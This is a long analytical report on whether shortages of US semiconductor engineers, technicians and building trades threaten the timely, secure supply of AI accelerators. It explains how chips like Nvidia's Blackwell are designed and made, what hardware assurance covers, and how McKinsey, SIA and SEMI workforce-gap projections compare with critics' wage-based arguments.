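# Does the shortage of semiconductor workers make the supply of AI chips less safe?

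## How AI chips are made, who does the work and what assurance means

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market, while Google, Amazon and others design their own accelerators. Few companies can manufacture such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), makes the processors for all four leading US designers, as the research group Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Industry groups say there are too few engineers and technicians to design and make chips as fast as customers want them. If they are right, the shortage could raise prices, delay accelerators, keep production in the few places that already have skilled staff, let flaws or sabotage go unnoticed, or spread trade secrets as companies hire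 each other's people.

The effect of a worker shortage depends largely on which workers are missing. The four relevant groups are design and verification engineers, process engineers, equipment technicians, and the building trades that construct fabs, the factories where chips are made. These groups work at different points in a chip's production and train in different ways, and a shortage of one implies little about the others.

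### One accelerator, from specification to data centre

Blackwell, the Nvidia GPU that filled many of the data centres built in 2025 and 2026, has 208 billion transistors, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). Like any accelerator, it began as a list of requirements. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie explain that designers next settle the structure of the circuit, design its building blocks or license ready-made ones from other firms, and specify how the blocks connect. Software then translates this abstract model into a physical layout. The designers fit the chip to the foundry's manufacturing process, using a kit of data the foundry supplies, so they can't easily take a finished design to another foundry.

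All this takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge accelerator. Google deployed the second generation of its accelerator, the TPU, 27 months after the first, and the next two generations each came 15 months after the one before, although the design work may have overlapped. Nvidia and AMD each employ tens of thousands of people.

At the same time, engineers do verification, which means checking the design against its specification before manufacture. They simulate the circuit, scan its code for errors and prove mathematically that parts of its logic are correct. Unlike a software company, which can patch a mistake after release, a chip company that finds one in silicon may need a respin, a corrected version of the chip that requires new masks and another manufacturing run. At a US government workshop on chip security, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida said that whatever security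 checks engineers run early on, they still have to verify the physical layout and then the manufactured chip (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). He added that companies still work to market deadlines of roughly six to nine months, although designs have become more complex.

Design and verification engineers usually have degrees in electrical or computer engineering. How long a new engineer takes to become productive is poorly documented. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), the fullest recent account of the US chip workforce, covers wafer fabrication and deliberately excludes chip design.

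The finished layout goes to mask-makers. A photomask works like a stencil for light, and a chip needs many of them, since each layer has its own pattern. Machines write the patterns with beams of light or electrons, and staff inspect the masks closely, because a defect in a mask can appear on every wafer the fab prints with it.

The next step is wafer fabrication. A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, develop the exposed pattern, etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare, and repeat the process for the next layer. After hundreds of steps, the wafer carries transistors and, above them, the metal wiring that connects them. TSMC fabricates Blackwell wafers in Taiwan and, since October 2025, at a fab near Phoenix, Arizona.

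The process is almost fully automated, including wafer handling. The people who oversee, repair and improve it fall into two groups with very different careers.

Process engineers develop and tune the manufacturing steps. Much of their work is aimed at raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. They need at least a bachelor's degree, and some specialities require a doctorate. In a 2023 survey by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which Karsten and Koslosky cite, companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of specialised training on top of their degree.

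Equipment technicians install, calibrate, maintain and repair the machines. Most have less than a four-year degree, and employers hire nearly all of them from near the fab. Community colleges in the Phoenix area, working with Intel and TSMC, offer a ten-day, forty-hour course on cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools. Intel is piloting a one-year apprenticeship for the technicians who look after a fab's mechanical, electrical, vacuum and chemical systems. Other colleges offer associate's degrees, which normally take two years. The ten-day course is only an introduction, and Karsten and Koslosky think the longer programmes suit technicians better because machines and processes keep changing. Even an associate's degree takes much less time than a doctorate, and industry participants at a roundtable behind their study worried less about technicians than about people with advanced degrees, because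 colleges can expand technician training fairly quickly.

None of these people can start work until the fab is built. Building it takes electricians and pipefitters, preferably with cleanroom experience, and in the United States workers in these trades have long trained through apprenticeships. The crews disperse when the building is finished, and the next project has to assemble them again. A shortage of pipefitters can therefore delay a new fab for months without affecting the output of fabs already running.

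Besides a processor, each Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data close to the processor and feed it in quickly. To make a stack, a memory company fabricates memory chips on its own wafers, piles them up and connects them through vertical channels. Three companies do this: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in Taiwan and Japan. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of what the leading US designers spent on chip components.

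Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory closely in one unit. Every processor wafer from TSMC's Arizona fab, including those for American-made Blackwells, travels about 7,000 miles across the Pacific because all of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging is in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. There TSMC cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies. For each Blackwell, it mounts two dies and the eight memory stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon wiring. Testers check the dies before packaging, so that a bad one doesn't spoil an expensive assembly, and test the finished unit afterwards, including at extreme temperatures and voltages.

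Process engineers and equipment technicians also run memory fabs and packaging lines, but the American training figures may not apply to those workers. Karsten and Koslosky exclude both design and packaging, and no plant in the United States makes or packages HBM. Their evidence applies directly to only one stage of Blackwell's production, making the wafers, and only to the wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona.

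Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then build the packaged GPUs into trays and racks for data centres. This last stage involves far more companies than the earlier ones. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the production of Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls this stage much harder to trace than making the chips. The work is closer to general electronics assembly than to chipmaking, so a shortage of chip engineers affects it less directly.

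### What assurance means, and what it leaves out

Hardware assurance is justified confidence that a chip does what its specification says, and nothing else, over its life. In *System Hardware Assurance*, Bear, Davidson and colleagues describe this as functioning "as intended and only as intended". The second half is much harder to establish, because an engineer can test whether a chip does each thing in its specification, but nobody has a list of everything else that a chip with 208 billion transistors might do. Bear and colleagues give the example of a laptop camera that works perfectly when switched on, but also works when switched off. It would pass a test of its advertised functions. They accept that engineers cannot currently determine or predict every unintended thing a chip might do, so assurance comes in degrees and never amounts to proof.

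The US National Security Agency (NSA) defines assurance more narrowly. In *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), its guidance on custom chips for American defence systems, assurance concerns unexpected behaviour that an adversary has caused or could exploit. The NSA sets three levels of assurance, based on how much harm would follow if the system failed or an enemy subverted it. The level also determines which attackers a defence programme must guard against, from those with minimal resources to those backed by a state. In August 2026 the agency added a catalogue of threats to custom chips in 18 categories, including design software and licensed design blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. All this guidance was written for weapons and other defence systems, and a cloud company buying accelerators doesn't have to follow it.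 The company also worries about honest mistakes that make a chip give wrong answers, and the NSA's definition leaves these out if no enemy could exploit them.

"Less safe" can mean four different things for the supply of AI chips, and assurance covers only some of them.

Interrupted supply means that chips arrive late or not at all, for example because a fab opens behind schedule or an earthquake stops production. Assurance does not affect this, because a blockade can hold up even a flawless chip.

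Accidental flaws are mistakes in design or manufacture that survive the checks. Assurance in the broad sense is partly about catching these.

Deliberate tampering includes the hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), an attacker would most plausibly insert one during design or manufacture, and could build it to stay inactive in ordinary tests and activate only under rare conditions. Changes to firmware, the software built into a device, are more likely later, during programming or repair. The paper studies microcontrollers, which are far simpler than accelerators, but accelerators go through the same kinds of stages.

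Theft gives a rival company or country chip designs or manufacturing methods. The stolen design and all the chips its owner later sells may still be sound.

These risks overlap somewhat. An accidental flaw becomes a security problem once an attacker finds it. Counterfeit chips may come from theft, from a manufacturer's secret overproduction, or from rejects that someone has retrieved and relabelled. Sabotage can interrupt supply without altering any chips. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), Mike Lyden of Draper Laboratory argued that cyberattacks meant to disrupt operations are a more probable threat than sophisticated trojans. The four risks are still worth separating because different workers guard against each.

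### From unfilled jobs to unsafe chips

People who work on chip security often treat staffing as part of the problem. Participants in a January 2026 workshop put workforce development among five priorities for hardware security, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026); NIST is the US standards agency. Speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted more skilled people at every level, from fabrication technicians to security architects. These are informed opinions about what would help. They don't establish that a lack of staff has made any chip less safe, and to establish that one would need a chain of three claims:

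1. Employers cannot fill jobs at the pay they offer.
2. Because of this, production slows, stays where the workers already are, gets less checking, or loses staff to rivals.
3. One of the four risks rises as a result.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. The first depends heavily on the words "at the pay they offer". A fab that can't find technicians at $30 an hour might find plenty at $40, in which case it is short of technicians because it isn't willing to pay more. The second can be false because something other than staff limits production, or because managers protect the important work and leave the less important jobs empty. Companies may also respond to a shortage by training people, which takes money and time but needn't mean that any chip is checked less.

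The third claim is easy to overlook because slower production or less thorough checking already sounds dangerous. But a delay may only make chips more expensive, and a skipped check does harm only if there was a problem to find and no later check finds it. An engineer who leaves for a competitor legally takes her skills with her and may take no secrets. Concentrating production in one region matters for supply only if a disruption there would not have happened elsewhere, or if production spread over several regions would have kept going.

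The four groups of workers also work at different points in the chain. A shortage of electricians can delay a new fab, but it doesn't directly affect the verification of a design. A shortage of verification engineers can let a flaw through or delay a design without slowing a fab that has other chips to make. A shortage of process engineers raises broader concerns, because they affect how many chips a fab makes and how many of those work, and they know manufacturing methods that a rival would like to have. An argument that goes from vacancies for technicians to hardware trojans moves from one group of workers to another, so it needs evidence connecting the two.

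### When workers are the binding constraint

The second claim in the chain, that unfilled jobs change production, depends on the economic concept of a binding constraint. An input is a binding constraint if adding a little more of it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs would not.

Suppose a fab has enough tools to process 100 wafers a day and enough staff to process 80. It produces the smaller number:

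$$\text{output} = \min(100, 80) = 80 \text{ wafers a day}$$

Staff are the binding constraint. If the fab hires enough people to handle another 10 wafers, output rises to 90. If it buys tools for another 20 instead, output stays at 80 and the new tools stand idle. Once the fab has staff for 100 wafers, tools become the binding constraint and further hiring doesn't raise output. The fab might still advertise jobs then, to replace people who leave or to prepare for an expansion, so a vacancy by itself doesn't show that a lack of workers is limiting output.

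Real fabs have more options than this, which matters for safety. The managers could run all 100 wafers with the staff they have and accept less maintenance and inspection. If each wafer yields 60 working chips with full maintenance and inspection but 48 with less, then running 80 wafers with full care or 100 with less gives the same 4,800 working chips a day. The shortage leaves tools idle in the first case and lowers the yield in the second, where the final tests have more bad chips to catch.

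The fab is also only one of several stages. If it already makes the 60 wafers a day that its packaging plant can handle, hiring more people at the fab raises the number of wafers but not the number of finished accelerators.

Epoch AI found that advanced packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's output of the type they needed. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and during 2025 the bottleneck moved to memory, where Epoch AI expects it to stay through 2027. Processor wafers were less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity and could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers.

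Because memory was so scarce in late 2025, hiring another process engineer at a processor fab would probably have added few accelerators. Hiring the same engineer at an HBM plant might have added some, if the plant was short of people rather than machines or cleanroom space.

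## The view that too few workers will slow chip production

Chip companies are building more new fabs in the United States than they have for decades, and several organisations close to the industry expect employers to struggle to fill jobs and fabs to open late or run below capacity as a result. The main ones are SEMI, a global association of chip companies and their suppliers; the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies; and the consultancy McKinsey. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, largely share the concern.

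Their argument starts with the long decline in American chip manufacturing jobs, which had fallen 43% from their peak in 2000, according to McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*. Over those years, teachers and careers advisers stopped routinely recommending the industry. After Congress passed the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip production in the United States, companies announced projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can buy the machines for a new fab abroad, but it has to find most of its technicians locally, and universities need years to produce more engineers. McKinsey's *How semiconductor companies can fill the expanding talent gap* points out that companies have also put many new fabs far from where experienced staff live.

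The fabs will also be hiring at about the same time. Jon Taylor, an executive at Samsung's chip division, told CNBC that he was very worried about the supply of technical staff for the company's new fabs in Texas, and that other chipmakers were after the same people, according to 凤凰网's *美国砸重金抢回芯片制造，却卡在一个现实难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. The industry's lobby group warned that a shortfall of workers would put American competitiveness, innovation and ultimately national security at risk (SIA, 2024).

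### The 2026 projection

McKinsey published the most recent numbers in July 2026, in a National Landscape Analysis with the SEMI Foundation, SEMI's workforce arm. Quinn reports the main figures in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. McKinsey looked at more than $390 billion of announced investment and estimated that the industry will need about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030 (104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists). It expects about 62,000 people to be available. That leaves a workforce gap of 127,000, where the gap is projected job openings minus projected new workers over a stated period.

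The published range, however, runs from 127,000 to 157,000. The upper figure probably depends on training programmes funded under the CHIPS Act, from which the analysts expect about 31,000 workers. If the 62,000 includes those workers, and the programmes then produce nobody, the gap grows:

$$189{,}000 - 62{,}000 = 127{,}000$$

$$189{,}000 - (62{,}000 - 31{,}000) = 158{,}000$$

Rounding would explain the remaining thousand. McKinsey built an earlier range the same way, assuming that the programmes fully succeed at one end and fail at the other. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *157,000 workers short* (2026) presents the whole range as the result of leaving training as it is, but that describes only the upper end.

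The upper end is also the figure that gets repeated. Shari Liss, who leads SEMI's work on talent and manages a training programme funded by the CHIPS Act, told Yu (2026), in *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*, of a shortage of as many as 157,000 workers. If the arithmetic above is right, her figure is based on the assumption that programmes like her own add no workers.

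McKinsey's analysts expect demand for workers to accelerate after 2027, when several fabs will be increasing production at once. In *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*, Eastland and Smillie list projects at risk, including TSMC's plan for a dozen fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, Micron's memory fabs in New York, Samsung's fab in Texas and Intel's already delayed fab in Ohio. Some of these projects matter a great deal for AI accelerators. Packaging plants in Arizona, for example, could end the need to ship Blackwell wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

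Still, the 189,000 covers the whole American chip industry, including fabs that make chips for cars, weapons and household appliances. TSMC has been recruiting for about 6,000 jobs at its first three Arizona fabs, according to 凤凰网, which is about 3% of the total. TSMC, which has the most valuable orders in the business, could have all the staff it wanted even if the industry were short of 100,000 people, or it could lack one kind of specialist in a year when the national total looked fine. The figures for Arizona are more relevant. Quinn reports a projected gap there of about 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030, though Intel and others in the state will be hiring from the same pool.

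This also leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make most of an accelerator's parts. Built In's *Billions of Investment in Advanced Chips, but Who Will Build Them?* reports that Deloitte, another consultancy, estimates the world will be short of more than a million skilled chip workers by 2030. That total is too broad to show whether SK hynix can staff a memory line.

### Why the projections differ

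Two older projections that still circulate are much lower. SIA (2023), working with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, projected that the United States would be short 67,000 technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030. McKinsey had earlier estimated a shortage of 59,000 to 146,000 workers by 2029, counting only engineers and technicians.

虎嗅网's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026), a Chinese commentary on American chip policy, notes that SIA repeated its earlier figure of 67,000 in its 2026 industry report without recalculating it. The forecasters had expected the industry to create about 115,000 jobs by 2030, and thought that 67,000 of them might go unfilled if degree completion rates stayed the same. Natcast, a non-profit that ran a federal chip research centre, gave the total need behind the projection as 238,000 workers. That is more than twice the number of new jobs, presumably because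 SIA also counted replacements for people who leave.

| Projection | Period | Workers needed | Expected supply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, 2023 | 2023–2030 | 238,000 | 171,000 | 67,000 |
| McKinsey, earlier analysis | 2024–2029 | 163,000 | 17,000 to at least 104,000 | 59,000–146,000 |
| McKinsey and SEMI Foundation, 2026 | 2026–2030 | 189,000 | 31,000–62,000 | 127,000–157,000 |

The projections differ most in how many workers they expect to be available. Most of the supply figures in the table are calculated by subtracting the gap from the need. SIA projected the largest need but nearly the smallest gap, because it expected more than 20,000 suitable people to be available each year. McKinsey's 2026 analysis expects about 12,000 a year at most. The two disagree more about how many students will choose to work in American fabs than about how many people those fabs will need.

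The lower end of McKinsey's range for the shortage more than doubled between its two analyses, from 59,000 to 127,000 workers. Higher demand for workers accounts for 26,000 of the increase, and lower expected supply accounts for the other 42,000. The earlier analysis estimated that training programmes would add 87,000 workers if they fully succeeded, which was the difference between a shortage of 146,000 and one of 59,000. By 2026, McKinsey's analysts were counting on 31,000. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but most of the increase in the shortage seems to reflect lower expectations for training.

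All three projections come from organisations that stand to gain from a high estimate. SIA's and SEMI's member companies would benefit if taxpayers paid for more of their training. The SEMI Foundation also runs the national training network that the government set up to close the gap, and SEMI (2026) cited the 59,000 to 146,000 range while promoting its own worker certification scheme. McKinsey sells advice to companies with hiring problems, and follows its earlier projection with a list of strategies for solving them. These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they are a reason to examine the assumptions closely, particularly those that an outsider wouldn't notice in the headline figure.

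### One projection worked through

McKinsey's earlier analysis is the easiest to take apart, because its authors published the rates they used. According to McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024), 52% of American engineering graduates take engineering jobs, and 3% of those who do so join the chip industry. That makes about 1,500 new chip engineers a year. Working backwards gives the number of graduates who take any engineering job in a year:

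$$\frac{1{,}500}{0.03} = 50{,}000$$

On the other side of the ledger, McKinsey expected the industry to need 88,000 more engineers over the six years from 2024 to 2029. Suppose that all of them had to be new graduates:

$$\frac{88{,}000}{6} \approx 14{,}700 \text{ a year}, \qquad \frac{14{,}700}{50{,}000} \approx 29\%$$

Chip companies would have to recruit 29 of every 100 new engineers, up from three now. Doubling their share to 6% would add only 9,000 people over the six years. McKinsey also assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2% a year, but this makes the yearly pool only about 10% bigger by the end of the period, which is too little to make much difference. The projection therefore shows that new graduates can't fill these jobs under any likely assumption about which careers they will choose.

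This doesn't mean the jobs will stay empty. The method leaves out several ways companies can respond to a shortage, most obviously by paying more. McKinsey held the 3% constant for the whole period, but that share resulted from students' choices at the pay and conditions then on offer. Eastland and Smillie report that most of them prefer better-paid fields related to software. A model with a fixed share can't show what would happen if chip companies matched those salaries.

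Companies can also hire people who graduated years ago. McKinsey estimated in 2026 that Arizona could close its projected gaps by moving about 5% of the engineers and 2% of the technicians in related industries into chip jobs. The 5,900 missing engineers would come from a pool of roughly 118,000. Recruiting that many looks difficult, but much more achievable than filling the gap from a single year's graduates.

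Those engineers would still need one to two years of training, however. To have them fully trained when a fab opens in 2028, a company has to hire them in 2026 or 2027, before the fab has anything to sell. Aerospace and defence companies will also try to keep them. This seems a better argument for the industry's view than the headline gap, because it explains how a shortage could slow production even in a country with plenty of engineers.

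Demand for workers isn't fixed either. McKinsey derived it from the production capacity that companies had announced, and companies often change their plans. When a company postpones a fab, the jobs drop out of the calculation, whether the company lacks customers or can't find staff. The projected gap will therefore not appear as 157,000 empty posts in 2030, even if the industry's fears come true. Hiring and higher pay will close some of it, and some will disappear along with the projects that would have created the jobs. Only delays caused by a lack of staff would support the view that too few workers will slow production, and the size of the projected gap doesn't show how common those delays will be.

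McKinsey's demand figures could also be too low, because they appear to count only growth even though its analysts describe the rate at which people leave the industry as substantial. A fab that replaces ten experienced engineers with ten graduates has the same headcount but much less skill.

The projections also cover the building trades only in passing, though McKinsey's analysts considered the shortage of these workers a serious problem in its own right. The American construction industry already had more than 400,000 unfilled jobs before the recent increase in federal infrastructure spending. Most apprenticeships take four years, and fewer than 35% of apprentices finish. A shortage of electricians would slow chip production sooner than a shortage of engineers. People usually cite TSMC's first Arizona fab, which opened late, as the example.

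### What employers report now

A forecast for 2030 can't be checked yet, so evidence about existing vacancies deserves more weight. In the survey behind the 2026 analysis, 73% of employers reported significant difficulty in hiring engineers, 48% in hiring technicians and 33% in filling computer science jobs. In an earlier industry survey by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), companies ranked the availability and cost of labour and the retention of skilled workers as bigger challenges than foreign competition.

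The BIS result is somewhat unclear because the survey put the availability and cost of workers into one category. A company that could find plenty of engineers but thought them too expensive would have given the same answer as a company that could find none. Companies also named foreign competition as their single greatest challenge more often than anything else.

Karsten and Koslosky, the CSET researchers, cite the nearest thing to an actual count of missing workers. By that estimate, American chip manufacturing was about 13,000 workers short in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople, and 5% of engineering posts were empty. The industry employed about 345,000 people, so the shortage was less than 4% of its workforce. That year was also unusually busy for hiring. Companies advertised 25,000 jobs for engineers and technicians in 2022, according to McKinsey's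 *New tactics for new talent*, twice as many as in 2021 and three times as many as in 2020. The estimated shortage was a tenth of what McKinsey now projects for 2030, and employment in the wider electronic components industry has fallen since 2022.

Karsten and Koslosky also studied job advertisements to find out what fabs are looking for. They took a large commercial database of American postings and kept only those for production occupations at companies that run fabs, whether for their own designs or for other firms. Many advertisements describe the employer at length, so a search for chipmaking terms would also have caught jobs in accounting or sales. To avoid this, they used a language model to remove the company descriptions first. This left 3,441 postings from 31 employers between January 2023 and April 2025.

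Engineers made up the largest group, followed by technicians and software developers. Skills in electronics manufacturing appeared 562 times as often in these postings as in all American job postings, and skills in what the database calls micro manufacturing appeared 429 times as often. Karsten and Koslosky conclude that workers are unlikely to pick up such skills elsewhere and that courses have to teach them explicitly. This is plausible and fits the long training times that companies report. But the researchers selected the postings by searching for terms from chip production, so some of the difference was inevitable.

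A larger limitation is that the study contains little about TSMC, the one company that makes the processors for the leading AI accelerators. Intel advertised the most jobs, followed by companies including Micron, BAE Systems and Texas Instruments, while TSMC and Samsung had few postings that met the criteria. The sample therefore describes the workers American chipmakers in general were seeking. The researchers also counted what employers asked for but did not measure how long each job stayed open, so the study doesn't show which jobs were hard to fill.

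At CSET's roundtable in May 2025, participants from chip companies, trade associations and government agencies worried more about a shortage of people with advanced degrees than about a shortage of technicians, partly because immigration rules may keep out the foreign graduates on whom the companies depend. SIA's projection supports this emphasis, since about 17,400 of the 27,300 engineers that SIA expected to be missing would need a master's degree or a doctorate, according to 虎嗅网. Most of the participants had an interest in looser visa rules, and Karsten and Koslosky record that industry advocates were telling Congress about the same shortages in 1999. That the complaint has lasted so long may mean that governments never fixed the problem, but it also means that the industry has managed to operate with it.

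If the participants are right, the total gap is a poor predictor of production. A fab with 200 vacancies for technicians can train people on a course, but a fab that lacks only five engineers who know how to raise the yield of a new process might wait years for them. No projection counts such specialists separately from the other 104,000 engineers.

### The training response

The federal government's main response to the shortage is the National Network for Microelectronics Education, which the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department fund. It is meant to let colleges share courses, instructors and expensive cleanrooms, so that each doesn't have to build its own. The SEMI Foundation runs the network, with an initial award of $40 million and up to $160 million more over five years, according to SEMI's *The National Network for Microelectronics Education* (2025).

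In May 2026 the network launched four regional groups, covering the Southwest, the Northeast, the South, and the Pacific and mountain states. Together they connect more than 325 schools, colleges, employers and agencies, and NSF expects each to receive up to $20 million over five years. When applications opened, the trade publication I-Connect007 reported that the organisers planned as many as eight groups. The Midwest, where Intel is building its Ohio fab, doesn't yet have one.

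The sums are small compared with the shortage SEMI describes. Divided among the 127,000 workers in the lower estimate, $200 million is less than $1,600 each. That might pay for better coordination and some short courses, but not for many master's degrees. The analysts who made the 2026 projection think better coordination is much of what is needed. According to TechEd Magazine's summary, they think the country has many good programmes that are too small and poorly connected, and that students hear about the industry too late. The evidence that students hear too late is thin, since it includes a survey of only 25 graduates.

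Federal support has also proved unreliable. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's CHIPS Act office reported nearly $300 million in workforce funds for more than 25 manufacturing sites and a further $250 million for the National Semiconductor Technology Center (CHIPS for America, 2025). Later that year, the government withdrew funding from Natcast, which ran the centre and had made closing the talent gap one of its three priorities. McKinsey's upper estimates seem to assume that the programmes contribute nothing, which is pessimistic, but the loss of Natcast's funding makes those estimates harder to dismiss.

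Even successful programmes would mostly produce technicians. Quinn reports that the 31,000 workers McKinsey expects from CHIPS-funded training would come largely through technician courses, and Eastland and Smillie write that the same programmes have barely reduced the need for engineers. Public money is therefore doing most to increase the supply of technicians, although CSET's roundtable was more worried about the supply of engineers.

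Whether those courses lead to jobs depends on whether companies are hiring when the students finish. According to TechEd Magazine, short courses and apprenticeships run with employers' help can place about 70% to 90% of their students when tied to actual hiring. Rio Salado College in Arizona now offers a free three-month course that includes a possible interview with a major chipmaker, and Yu found a 64-year-old schoolteacher and a recently laid-off software developer among the students. More than 900 people completed the Phoenix area's ten-day course, but when researchers surveyed graduates, a sizeable share were still looking for work because chip companies had slowed their hiring.

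## The view that pay and hiring cycles explain the vacancies

If American chip companies lacked workers in general, the people who trained for chip jobs in Phoenix should have found work easily. Some critics of the industry's forecasts think there is no general shortage. In their view, employers have vacancies because they pay too little, overwork their staff, and hire and lay off as demand for chips rises and falls. Ron Hira of Howard University has made a similar argument about scientists and engineers as a whole. The Institute for Policy Studies (2024), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, applied it to chip workers in a report that urged the government to demand better jobs in return for its subsidies.

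### The wage test

Economists usually measure a shortage against a wage. If fabs want 1,000 technicians at $30 an hour and only 900 people will work for that, the fabs are 100 short. They should then raise pay to compete for workers. Higher pay attracts people from other trades and leads some employers to manage with fewer staff, until fabs want only as many technicians as they can hire. So if a shortage lasts for years, pay should rise faster for the scarce workers than for everyone else.

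A fab may still have a good reason to keep pay down and put up with vacancies. Suppose it employs 1,000 technicians at $30 an hour and could attract another 50 at $33. It can't easily pay the newcomers more than the people working beside them, so everyone gets $33:

$$1{,}050 \times 33 - 1{,}000 \times 30 = 4{,}650 \text{ dollars an hour}$$

$$\frac{4{,}650}{50} = 93 \text{ dollars an hour for each new technician}$$

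At that price the managers may prefer to leave the jobs empty. They can truthfully say they can't find technicians at the pay they offer, even though the technicians exist and would come for 10% more. Vacancy counts alone look the same in this case as in a real lack of people, so the critics want to look at pay and employment as well.

Average pay can mislead too. If a fab gives 100 employees earning $50 an hour a 5% rise and then hires 20 trainees at $35, average pay falls to about $49.60. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the fab had no trouble finding staff. The test works properly only when it compares pay for people in the same occupation with similar experience.

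### Pay, promotion and schedules

Hira objects that claims of a shortage tend to rest on faulty predictions and ignore slowing wage growth. The Institute for Policy Studies adds that the industry doesn't need many more people. It cites a government forecast that employment in chips and other electronic components would grow by roughly 3,000 jobs a year, reaching 417,000 by 2032. American universities awarded 140,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2022.

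Those numbers leave out replacement hiring, which is one reason a projected gap of up to 157,000 workers looks far too high beside them. If 5% of the industry's 396,000 employees leave each year, employers have to hire nearly 20,000 people a year just to stay the same size. The degree count also covers every branch of engineering, including civil engineering. It shows that the country produces plenty of engineers whom chip companies could train, but not that it produces enough chip engineers.

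The institute has better evidence on why people leave. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 53% of semiconductor and electronics workers said in 2023 that they were likely to leave their jobs within three to six months, up from 40% two years earlier. Far fewer will have left, but the reasons they gave included poor prospects for promotion and inadequate pay. A technician at Micron's fab in Virginia told the institute about getting annual rises of 5 to 10 cents an hour over five years, plus a single adjustment of $1. A colleague with 23 years' experience earned only a dollar or two more, and experienced people are hard to keep when a company pays so little extra for experience.

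Pay varies widely between jobs, however. In 2023, production workers in the industry earned an average of $46,070 a year, maintenance and repair workers $66,320, and engineers $129,810. Many of the production workers assemble electronic parts and have little to do with advanced chips. Low pay may plausibly explain vacancies on the production line, but employers report the most difficulty hiring engineers. Engineers may still find the pay poor compared with software, since computer specialists in the same industry averaged $141,470. They may also dislike the hours. Engineers at one of Intel's sites complained of working up to 80 hours a week and rotating between day and night shifts.

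TSMC's early trouble in Arizona fits this account quite well. According to Fortune (2023), the company pays above-market rates in Taiwan, where many workers have technical degrees, but in the United States it faced rivals such as Intel that would pay very high salaries for scarcer talent. Twelve-hour days were standard. TSMC could presumably have hired more easily by paying more or demanding less. But under the wage test, companies would also bid up the pay of scarce workers in a genuine shortage, so the case gives some support to the industry's view too.

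None of this shows whether pay has been rising unusually fast. AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) puts average hourly earnings in chip manufacturing at $57.78 in February 2026, about 55% above the average for all private industries. But an industry full of engineers would have high average pay with or without a shortage. Hourly earnings across the private sector grew 3.7% in the year to January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay for process engineers would have to be rising clearly faster than that to meet the test for a shortage.

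### Falling employment and layoffs

AMTEC, a staffing firm, also reports that employment in semiconductors and other electronic components fell 8%, from about 401,000 in early 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. It had partly recovered by October 2026, when the preliminary figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the series, was 376,800, up 7,300 from a year earlier. Small changes should be treated with caution because the bureau revises its estimates. It later raised its October 2025 figure from 365,300 to 369,500, a revision more than half the size of the following year's growth.

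The series is also a rough measure of chipmaking. About 78,000 of the 244,500 production and other non-supervisory workers it covered in October 2026 made capacitors, connectors and similar parts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The series leaves out most companies that only design chips, whose workers the industry includes in its own count of 345,000.

Employment in chipmaking alone followed a similar path. *Latest Census Data on Employment and Shipments in Semiconductors Manufacturing* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024) puts it at 185,370 in January 2020. *Comments and Discussion* (Chodorow-Reich, 2025) shows that it stayed flat until May 2021, rose by about 20,000 by the end of 2022, levelled off, and began to fall in late 2024. American employers were still losing chip workers in 2025, even though worldwide chip sales grew by a quarter that year, largely because of AI.

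A fall in employment could mean that companies wanted fewer workers or that they couldn't replace those who left. AMTEC says that employers kept hiring throughout, and attributes the decline to resignations, retirements and consolidation at larger firms. Layoffs are easier to interpret, because a company rarely lays off the kind of workers it is struggling to hire.

In August 2024 Intel announced that it would cut 15% of its workforce, as many as 19,000 people, while it stood to receive nearly $8.5 billion in federal subsidies. In July 2025 it said it had largely completed another cut of about 15% and expected to end the year with about 75,000 core employees. A facilities technician told the Institute for Policy Studies that the company's cycles of hiring and firing had left colleagues with little confidence in their employers.

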